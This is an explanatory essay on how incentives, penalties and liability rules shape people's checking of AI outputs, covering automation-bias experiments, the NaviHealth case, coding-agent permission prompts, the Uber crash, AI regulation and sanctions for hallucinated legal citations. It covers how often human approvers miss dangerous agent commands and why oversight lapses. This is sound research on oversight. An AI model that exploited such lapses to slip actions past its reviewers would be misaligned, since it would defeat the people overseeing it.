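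In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI system. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Neither experiment attached consequences to accuracy, so participants were penalized no more for guessing than for admitting they didn't know.

In the next experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. Among people with access to AI, these stakes raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. People with stakes also asked for advice slightly less often, on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44. But they still declined only 2% of the time, compared with 1% without stakes.

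The researchers wondered whether people had forgotten about the money, so in another experiment they reminded participants of it before every question. Among people with AI, stakes raised the rate of declining to answer from 2% to 8%. Without AI, the rate rose from 32% to 41%. When the advice appeared automatically instead of on request, stakes raised the rate from 1% to 7%. People with AI and money at stake were still much more willing to answer than people with neither.

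In the first experiment with stakes, participants with AI got 17% of answers right and nearly all the rest wrong. They lost an average of about 6 cents a question, which they could have avoided by declining every time. A purely rational person would do this only with mistaken beliefs, and the participants did seem to have them. Their average confidence was 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it. Someone who thinks an answer is 73% likely to be right should give it, because answering makes money on average when the chance of being right is above 50%.

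The experiment therefore shows that stakes make people act more carefully on what they believe but do less to correct the belief. Marcoccia and colleagues also mention experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people who consulted an AI system that made errors became less accurate and more confident. Incentives did not eliminate the effect.

These questions were unusual, though. People who knew chatbots to be generally reliable had some reason to trust this one, and newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Participants also had ten cents at stake, which is much less than a job or a licence.

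### Bonuses for recruiters and accountability for pilots

Dell'Acqua offered larger sums in a field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications and judged whether the candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. Some recruiters worked without AI, while others had a system that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The instructions stated how accurate their system was.

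Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application, were more likely to follow the recommendation, and were less accurate than those with the 75% system. Dell'Acqua's model explains how this could happen. A recruiter can spend an amount of effort C to find out for certain whether a candidate is good, and does so only if the AI system leaves enough doubt. Suppose C is 0.2 on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. If the system gives a candidate a 60% chance of being good, the recruiter investigates and decides correctly. If a better system gives the candidate an 85% chance, the recruiter accepts that and is wrong 15% of the time.

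*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) makes the results look less like overreliance. By Collins's reading of the tables, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the stronger one. The stronger system alone would have been right about 85% of the time, so recruiters who had it would have done much better by accepting all of its output. They put in less effort but still overrode it too often.

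Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. It was only narrowly statistically significant, on a measure that included the recruiters' confidence. The instructions described the stronger system more favorably, so the wording may have affected the results along with the system's accuracy. He is more confident about the findings on time and effort.

Earlier researchers tested accountability instead of money. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people who felt accountable were less prone to automation bias. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reported that holding participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced both omission and commission errors.

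In *Automation Bias* (1998), by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer to an airline and a licensing authority, so an experimenter's request to justify their decisions probably added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, did check the automation more. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to do both.

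### When employers penalise disagreement

Operators sometimes accept an output that they believe is wrong because their employer punishes them for rejecting it. Suppose working independently takes the claims reviewer $5 of effort, and she expects it to also bring her $10 of trouble with her supervisor. The trouble lowers her threshold for accepting the system's output from 82.5% accuracy to 57.5%. Training her to spot more errors would not help much, because she would still expect trouble for working independently.

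The best-documented example is NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth that Ross and Herman (2023) investigated for the news outlet STAT. NaviHealth managed nursing-home stays for people with Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long each patient would need to stay by comparing them with a database of six million others. Case managers then decided whether to ask for more time or recommend that payment stop, and a company doctor made the final decision.

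According to internal documents, NaviHealth's target for 2022 was to keep stays within 3% of the days that the algorithm projected, and for 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1%. The company measured this across all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay no more than 101. Giving one of them an extra week would therefore mean sending others home a combined six days early.

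Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her workload. Another case manager, who had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week, said nobody could process so many cases properly. Managers audited records of case managers' conversations with patients and nursing homes, so the company was using monitoring to enforce the schedule.

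UnitedHealth said that NaviHealth does not use a tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so, and that doctors made adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth said that the target was one of several measures and that supervisors looked into why when someone missed it. Both sides agree that the target existed but dispute how much it influenced decisions. The accounts of pressure come from a few former employees, one of whom the company had fired.

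Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the case survived a major challenge and that Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, adds that a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over documents about the algorithm.

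The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that those who did won about 90% of the time. Potter explains that the "90% error rate" in news stories is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

The appeal rate affects incentives more. A case manager would feel pressure from the length-of-stay target every month but, with so few appeals, would almost never hear about a wrongly denied patient. When patients did appeal, NaviHealth's managers also asked what had gone wrong, because appeals lengthened the patients' stays.

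### Rewarding speed

An employer can discourage checking by rewarding speed, even if it does not penalise disagreement. A separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its system let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, which is too fast for anyone to read the files.

Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the more general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Employees often divide their time between work that the employer can measure and work that it can't. If the employer pays more for the measurable work, employees lose more pay for each minute they spend on the rest. They then spend less time on it, even if they don't mind doing it and the employer values it highly. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat salary can then be better than any bonus.

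Suppose a claims reviewer on a flat salary of $50 an hour spends 12 minutes on each file and catches 80% of the AI system's errors. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and each missed error costs the insurer $2,000, the average file costs $10 in wages and $8 in missed errors. The insurer then adds a bonus of $1 for every file completed, and the reviewer cuts the time to six minutes and catches only 30% of errors. Each file now costs $6 in pay, $4 less than before, but missed errors cost $28, so the total rises from $18 to $34.

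A speed bonus raises λ in the acceptance rule, because the minutes an operator spends solving one file could have gone towards finishing another. The saving appears in the next payroll, but many of the errors may never surface, so managers can believe for years that the bonus works.

One remedy is to measure care as well as speed, for instance by planting errors and checking whether operators catch them. Where that is too difficult, Holmström and Milgrom's analysis supports either weak incentives for speed or separate jobs for work that is easy to measure and work that isn't. The insurer could pay one team per file to enter data and pay another team a flat salary to review refusals. The flat salary would give the second team no reason to hurry, but it would also give them little incentive to concentrate.

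### Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent asks a software developer for permission many times a day, before it runs a command or changes a file, and the developer can read the request or just approve it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes a figure from the AI company Anthropic that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

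Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. During the task, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

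Anthropic was promoting an alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers were also working on somebody else's code, so they had nothing to lose from a disaster. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which would normally make people more careful.

Claude Code's users do check some output. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, as expected from the acceptance rule. A bad plan can waste an afternoon, the developer often knows better than the agent what the software should do, and there is only one plan to read. A single permission request, by contrast, is very likely to be harmless, and reading it interrupts other work.

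Many users have stopped checking altogether. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users made these choices deliberately, not through inattention, though they may have made them because they were tired of constant requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this tiredness "approval fatigue".

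### Attention that lapses whatever people earn

The rival explanation is that people cannot keep checking a system that is nearly always right, whatever their incentives. Drivers in the test-track study by Victor and colleagues had an obvious interest in avoiding a collision, yet more than a quarter crashed while looking at the obstacle. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) traced omission errors to declining vigilance. They attributed commission errors partly to people's failure to consider other information and partly to their belief that the machine was more likely to be right than they were.

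The decline among Anthropic's testers also fits this account. Their catch rate fell by more than two-thirds within a session, and there is no sign that their pay changed. But the decline fits the incentive account as well, because someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and so has less reason to read it.

Other evidence is hard to explain by lapses of attention. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, people with the targeted bonus followed the AI's answer on 10% of photographs where they could earn the bonus and 45% of those where they couldn't, so they were changing their behavior from one photograph to the next according to what it paid. The bonus had a much smaller effect on accuracy, which on the bonus photographs was only about a percentage point higher than that of people with no bonus.

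The two accounts can also be combined. In the claims example with planted errors, a reviewer's effort equals the expected bonus divided by how burdensome effort is. If tiredness triples that burden over the day, the same bonus produces a third of the effort, so a reviewer's effort might fall from 0.5 to about 0.17. The insurer could triple the bonus in the afternoon, but shorter shifts would probably be cheaper. No bonus will help if a reviewer is too tired to recognise an error at all.

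An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by paying some testers for each dangerous command they block and checking whether their catch rate still falls over a session. In the meantime, a deployer can ask people to approve fewer requests. This leaves them less tired, and if software handles the routine requests, the rest are more likely to be worth reading.

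## Who should bear the cost of an unchecked error

A deployer can reduce careless approvals by giving operators fewer requests and more time, but it has little reason to do so if someone else pays for the errors operators miss. In the earlier examples, each missed error costs the insurer $2,000. When the error is a wrongly refused claim, the insurer bears that cost only if the law makes it compensate the claimant. Otherwise the insurer keeps the money, and paying reviewers to be careful makes it worse off.

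### Liability, blame and accountability

*Legal liability* is a duty, enforceable by a court or regulator, to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) defines it as legal responsibility for one's actions, but also describes *vicarious liability*, under which an employer pays for harm that its employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself.

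Suppose a radiologist overlooks a tumour after software marks the scan as clear. The radiologist, the hospital that allowed four minutes for each scan and the developer whose model missed the tumour may all be *causally responsible*, because the patient might have been diagnosed earlier if any of them had acted differently. *Blame* is the moral judgement that someone should have acted differently. A colleague who knows about the four-minute limit may blame the hospital more than the radiologist. *Accountability* means having to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, such as a review board, and it need not lead to a lawsuit.

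Dekker (2026) argues in *Just culture* that an organisation can hold people accountable without blaming them, and that safety suffers when only courts decide which mistakes are culpable. One likely reason is that a radiologist who expects to be prosecuted will not report that the software has started missing small tumours.

### An incentive that acts after the harm

Liability works without monitoring because it applies only after someone has been harmed. It leaves the choice of precautions to whoever has to pay. In the claims example, careful reading costs $5 a file and reduces the average harm from missed errors from $28 to $8. If the developer could instead cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5% for $1 a file, the harm would fall to $7 without any extra reading. Careful reading would then reduce it by only another $5, which is what the reading costs. An insurer that must compensate claimants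 has reason to make this comparison, so a regulator doesn't need to work out which precaution is better.

The simplest rule is *strict liability*, under which the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the court has to work out how careful it was. The court does this only for the few harmful cases that reach it, and it can demand phone records and activity logs that an employer might never examine, but even these don't show how closely a reviewer was paying attention.

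Both rules depend on victims coming forward. If only one in ten wrongly refused claimants sues, an insurer that pays $2,000 to each one who sues expects to pay $200 per error and will spend too little on preventing errors.

### Operator, deployer or developer

A common principle in law and economics places liability on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian trace it to a 1972 article by Calabresi and Melamed. For a single error, that person is often the operator, since a radiologist already looking at a scan needs perhaps another minute to examine the rest of it. But few operators could pay the damages for a missed tumour, and greater liability does not make them more careful once it exceeds what they can pay. An employed radiologist also cannot decide to read fewer scans a day.

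The deployer can bear the cost of an unchecked error, since it usually has insurance or more money than its employees. It also sets the workload and the bonuses, chooses the AI system, and decides whether anyone reopens finished files. If the law makes the deployer pay, the deployer still can't see how much effort its employees make, but it can respond with random checks, planted errors or a slower pace, none of which a court could easily arrange.

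American law can hold a deployer liable vicariously or for *negligent supervision*, a failure to take reasonable care in training and overseeing the people who work for it. Vicarious liability generally does not extend to independent contractors, according to Gabison and Xian, although courts look at how much control the company exercised. A deployer might therefore try to escape liability by hiring its reviewers as contractors, who would probably have even less money to pay victims.

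A developer can correct a fault once for all its customers, which no radiologist or hospital can do. Gabison and Xian point out that users may be unable to recognise a defect in an AI system or, if they do recognise it, to change how the system works. Developers object that they cannot foresee every use of their systems and do not want to bear risks they cannot estimate. The developer of a model that summarises medical reports, for example, has no control over an insurer that uses the summaries to refuse claims in ten seconds.

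The companies could divide the risk by contract. Gabison and Xian cite Ronald Coase's argument that parties can bargain over liability once the law makes clear who initially bears it. A hospital could pay a developer more in return for a promise to cover the hospital's losses. But the patient is not a party to that contract, and an employed radiologist has little influence over it.

### A model of checking and hallucination

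A rule that makes operators more careful can make developers less careful. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model this conflict using an expert, such as a surgeon, who chooses between a safe course and a risky one. The surgeon can buy a recommendation from an AI firm. The AI system's *reliability* is the probability that it correctly identifies whether the risky operation would do harm. The rest of the time it hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The surgeon can pay to check for a hallucination but may fail to find one. The firm can spend money on reliability, but the surgeon cannot observe how much.

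After a favourable recommendation, a surgeon who operates without checking can expect

V − B × (S × H + d)

where V is what the surgeon gains from operating, B is the remaining chance of harm, H is the harm to the patient, and d is the damage to the surgeon's reputation and conscience. S is the share of the compensation that the surgeon must pay. It is 1 if the law makes the operator liable and 0 if it makes the developer liable.

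De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with a gain of 4, a harm of 20 and a reputational loss of 4. The operation would harm 30% of patients, so without AI the surgeon would not perform it. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. If the system is 50% reliable, a favourable recommendation leaves a 12.5% chance of harm. A liable surgeon bears both the harm and the reputational loss, so the expected payoff is 4 − 0.125 × 24 = 1 from operating unchecked and about 1.9 from checking first. If the developer pays the compensation, the surgeon can expect 3.5 from operating unchecked but only about 2.4 from checking and acting on the result, because checking means giving up some operations whose risks fall mostly on the developer.

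Operator liability therefore produces the right amount of checking in the model. But the developer then spends nothing on reliability, since it pays for no harm and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers do not see. Developer liability has the opposite effect. Solving the model with these values gives the following results, where the total gain is what remains after subtracting all harm and costs:

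| Reliability before the firm invests | Who is liable | Does the surgeon check? | Patients harmed per 100 cases | Total gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Surgeon | Yes | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | No | 5.5 | 0.99 |
| 80% | Surgeon | Yes | 0.6 | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 1.6 | 2.19 |
| 90% | Surgeon | No | 1.5 | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | No | 0.25 | 2.60 |

Operator liability does better when the system is mediocre and a check is likely to find an error. Developer liability does better once the system is about 65% reliable. At 80%, more patients are still harmed under developer liability, but more operations also succeed. At 90%, even a liable surgeon stops checking, so operator liability no longer protects anyone and only removes the developer's reason to improve the system. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology advances.

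Sharing the liability may not give both the surgeon and the developer a strong incentive to prevent errors. At 50% reliability, the surgeon starts to check only when bearing about 57% of the compensation. If the surgeon bears 60%, the developer raises reliability by only about one percentage point, compared with 13 when the developer bears everything, because it pays a smaller share and the surgeon's checks catch most of the hallucinations it would have paid for. For the same reason, experts who are better at checking can lead a developer to build a worse system.

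Another option is to make the developer pay only if the surgeon checked. This encourages both sides to take care, but someone has to prove that the surgeon checked and what the check found. If a court can verify only that the surgeon checked, a surgeon with these values will check to escape liability and then operate even after finding a hallucination. A hospital's record of a click on a box marked "reviewed" would show that the surgeon checked, but not what the check found.

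The conflict disappears if buyers can see how reliable a system is. The developer can then charge for improvements, and operator liability gives both sides the right incentives. In the example with 50% reliability, the total gain would rise to about 1.33, more than under either rule when reliability is hidden. Independent testing of AI systems could therefore strengthen the case for holding operators liable.

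De Chiara and colleagues assume that whoever is liable can pay in full, and they acknowledge that the best rule would change if they could not. The expert in their model both buys the AI system and decides how to use it, as a surgeon in private practice might. An employed surgeon does neither, and if the hospital pays the compensation, the surgeon has only reputation and conscience at stake, plus any incentives the hospital adds.

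### The moral crumple zone

The surgeon in the model can detect 80% of hallucinations, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about operators who have much less control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a *moral crumple zone* is an operator who takes the blame when a system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the instrument operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

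Elish finds a similar pattern in aviation. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be at fault. A deployer could shift blame in the same way by requiring a reviewer to confirm every decision, since any error that got through would then be the reviewer's.

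Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed for an accident instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a fault made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine give patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had already identified it, after months of work, by the time the accidents became public.

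She writes about how the public assigns blame, not who is legally liable, though she argues that public blame can influence legal liability. The objection matters for incentives as well as for fairness. When an operator lacks control, q(e) in the claims example hardly rises with effort, so the threat of liability cannot prevent many errors. It can still frighten good people away from the job, and it lets the company that could have prevented the failure avoid paying for it.

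### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Elish discusses the crash as a possible moral crumple zone, but she wrote before the investigation and the criminal case had ended. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

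The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. By design, it then held off braking for one second to let the operator take over, and after that it did not brake hard because the crash was no longer avoidable. According to preliminary findings reported by Fortune (2018), Uber had not designed the system to alert the operator.

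The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, but Vasquez looked up about one second before impact.

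The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had more control than the Therac-25 technicians or the operators at Three Mile Island. Putting her phone away would have taken almost no effort and would probably have saved Herzberg's life. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

But it also found that Uber had made such a failure more likely and more dangerous:

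- Uber had installed cameras that faced the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.
- About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests, because their radar might interfere with its own. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
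- It had no safety division, and it banned phone use in a general policy booklet that operators did not individually acknowledge.

The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

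In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this ranking. Vasquez had completed the test route 72 times, and Green considers a loss of vigilance inevitable after so many uneventful trips. He finds it inexplicable that the NTSB recognised this and still named her as the probable cause. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Still, the threat of punishment can more easily deter someone from choosing to stream a show for the whole trip than keep their mind from wandering.

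The NTSB does not assign legal liability, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. The local county attorney's office had once run a safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County (Jones Day, 2019). In March 2019, Yavapai's prosecutor wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and gave no further reasons. In the same letter, the prosecutor recommended that police investigate Vasquez further, according to BusinessLive's *Uber found not criminally liable for fatal self-driving car crash* (2019).

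Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at, saying the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car.

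The criminal law treated Vasquez much as Elish had feared, although she was not blameless. Uber also bore some of the cost, as it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Meyer, 2019). When it resumed testing elsewhere in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and used cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor within seconds if the driver looked away. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and changed the frequency of its radar so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

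Vasquez could not have ordered any of these changes. Before the crash, she already risked killing someone and being prosecuted, yet she still looked away from the road. Punishing careless drivers may deter some of them from using a phone, but only the company could install a system to detect when a driver used one anyway. The case supports making both the driver and the company liable, with the company bearing most of the financial cost.

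### Who pays under the EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act place oversight duties on providers and deployers. Under Article 99, those that breach their obligations face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

An employee who approves a wrong output does not pay these fines. The Act defines a deployer as whoever uses the system under their own authority, so a hospital is a deployer but its salaried radiologist is not. A radiologist in private practice could be one. The hospital could still give its employees some incentive to be careful, because the Act leaves it free to discipline those who are careless.

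The fines for breaching these articles deter nobody for now, because the duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amended Act postpones them to December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, they might not cover the software in the claims example, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not expressly mention a private insurer's decisions on claims.

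The fines also go to public authorities, not to victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient whose tumour was missed might be able to use it against the developer, but a claimant whose only loss is a refused payment could not. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to establish fault in claims over AI.

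### Relieving the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and protects the individual. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company called the *authorised self-driving entity* must take responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving.

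The company instead faces fines, orders to correct the problem and the loss of its authorisation. It also commits a crime if it gives regulators false or misleading safety information or withholds information they need. Under a separate law from 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim without waiting for the companies to settle who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

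The user-in-charge keeps some duties. If the car signals the user to take over, it must allow enough time, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. The user must therefore stay awake and fit to drive, but need not watch the road. Vasquez would not have qualified for this immunity, because Uber was testing an unfinished system that depended on her attention.

The Act fits De Chiara and colleagues' conclusion that liability should move to the developer once a system is reliable enough to need no checking. It also avoids the arrangement that Elish criticises, in which a company calls its car autonomous but holds the driver responsible for every failure. The protection depends on the government authorising only cars that really can drive themselves. Ministers did not plan to have the full scheme running until late 2027.

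### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

In medicine, liability has mostly stayed with the professional. A doctor is typically liable for negligence if the treatment fell below the standard of competent colleagues, and a hospital may be vicariously liable for doctors it employs. Few courts have decided how AI advice changes that standard, so researchers have put hypothetical cases to members of the public, who might serve on a jury.

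*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor.

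Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, told 1,334 participants about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI. This rose to 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed the flag. When the AI system had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, but the difference from 56% could easily be due to chance.

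These were reactions to short written stories, without the expert witnesses and deliberation of a real trial. But if actual juries react similarly, radiologists have a legal reason to act on every flag, including those they believe are wrong. They are unlikely to be sued for ordering an unnecessary scan or biopsy, but they may be sued for dismissing a flag that turns out to be right. Liability would then discourage radiologists from using the independent judgement that hospitals employ them for, much as NaviHealth's targets allegedly discouraged its case managers from disagreeing with the algorithm.

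Telling jurors how often the AI system is wrong may reduce this pressure. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants that the system often raised false alarms, the share who sided with the patient in the case of the dismissed brain bleed fell from 73% to 49%. The same information made little difference in the cancer case.

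## Sanctions on lawyers who file unchecked AI citations

Chatbots sometimes *hallucinate* court cases, with plausible names, judges and page numbers, and some lawyers copy them into filings without looking them up. Courts cannot monitor how lawyers prepare filings, so they punish the ones they catch. A judge can easily establish that a cited case does not exist, whereas jurors may struggle to decide whether a radiologist should have trusted an AI system's flag. Sanctions decisions are also public, which makes them an unusually visible test of penalties as a substitute for monitoring.

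### What a signature certifies

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing. By signing, she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. Anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in about a minute, and if the case does not exist, she either failed to check or lied. The judge can establish this without knowing whether she used a chatbot or how long she spent reading. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that most federal courts find a violation even when the lawyer did not know the case was fake.

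The rule has gaps, though. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing, and if she does, the opponent cannot bring the motion. A judge can act without a motion and without waiting, and most of these cases have started that way. But federal appeals courts disagree about how much fault a judge must find when acting alone, and the one that covers New York requires bad faith. In 2024 a judge there declined to sanction a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former attorney, after the lawyer cited three invented cases that Cohen had supplied. The judge found "extreme carelessness" at most, which is the conduct that a penalty for unchecked AI output needs to deter.

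English courts rely on lawyers' professional duties instead of a signature rule. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases, and in the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, in which 18 of 45 citations were to nonexistent cases. The judges warned that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. They listed penalties ranging from public admonition and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They also said guidance alone was not enough and called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

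### From a $5,000 fine to suspension

The first federal case was *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. Two New York lawyers had used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss their client's injury claim, and cited nine cases that did not exist. When the court asked for copies, they produced excerpts of the invented opinions. The judge found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. In Rodriguez's list of Rule 11 cases up to November 2025, penalties for a single lawyer ranged from $250 to $7,500, and courts sometimes added the opponent's legal fees.

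Other decisions cost lawyers more than a fine. Rodriguez, the legal-data company Vaquill and the law firm Steptoe describe these examples:

| Decision | Money | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, November 2023 | – | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, Florida, July 2025 | $85,567.75 in opponents' fees and costs | Dismissal, and two years of attaching the order to any new complaint in the district |
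| *Lnu v. Blanche*, federal appeals court in the West, June 2026 | $2,500 for each of two lawyers | Six-month suspension from that court |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi, June 2026 | Fines | All four lawyers removed from the case, two of them barred from the district for two years |

The largest American amount that Vaquill found is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case with orders in December 2025 and March 2026. Canada's highest is the $31,150 in costs that an Ontario lawyer had to pay the province's law society in June 2026 (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). In November the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, 2026).

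These are the extremes. By October 2026, Vaquill had counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the main public database of such cases. Only 158 listed a dollar amount above $1, and the median of those amounts was $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*. The database recorded a professional sanction in 116 entries, including some of those 158.

Judges also reduce penalties for lawyers who admit their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Leniency slightly weakens the incentive to check before filing, but it gives a lawyer who later discovers a fake citation a reason to tell the court before the judge relies on it.

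### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get.

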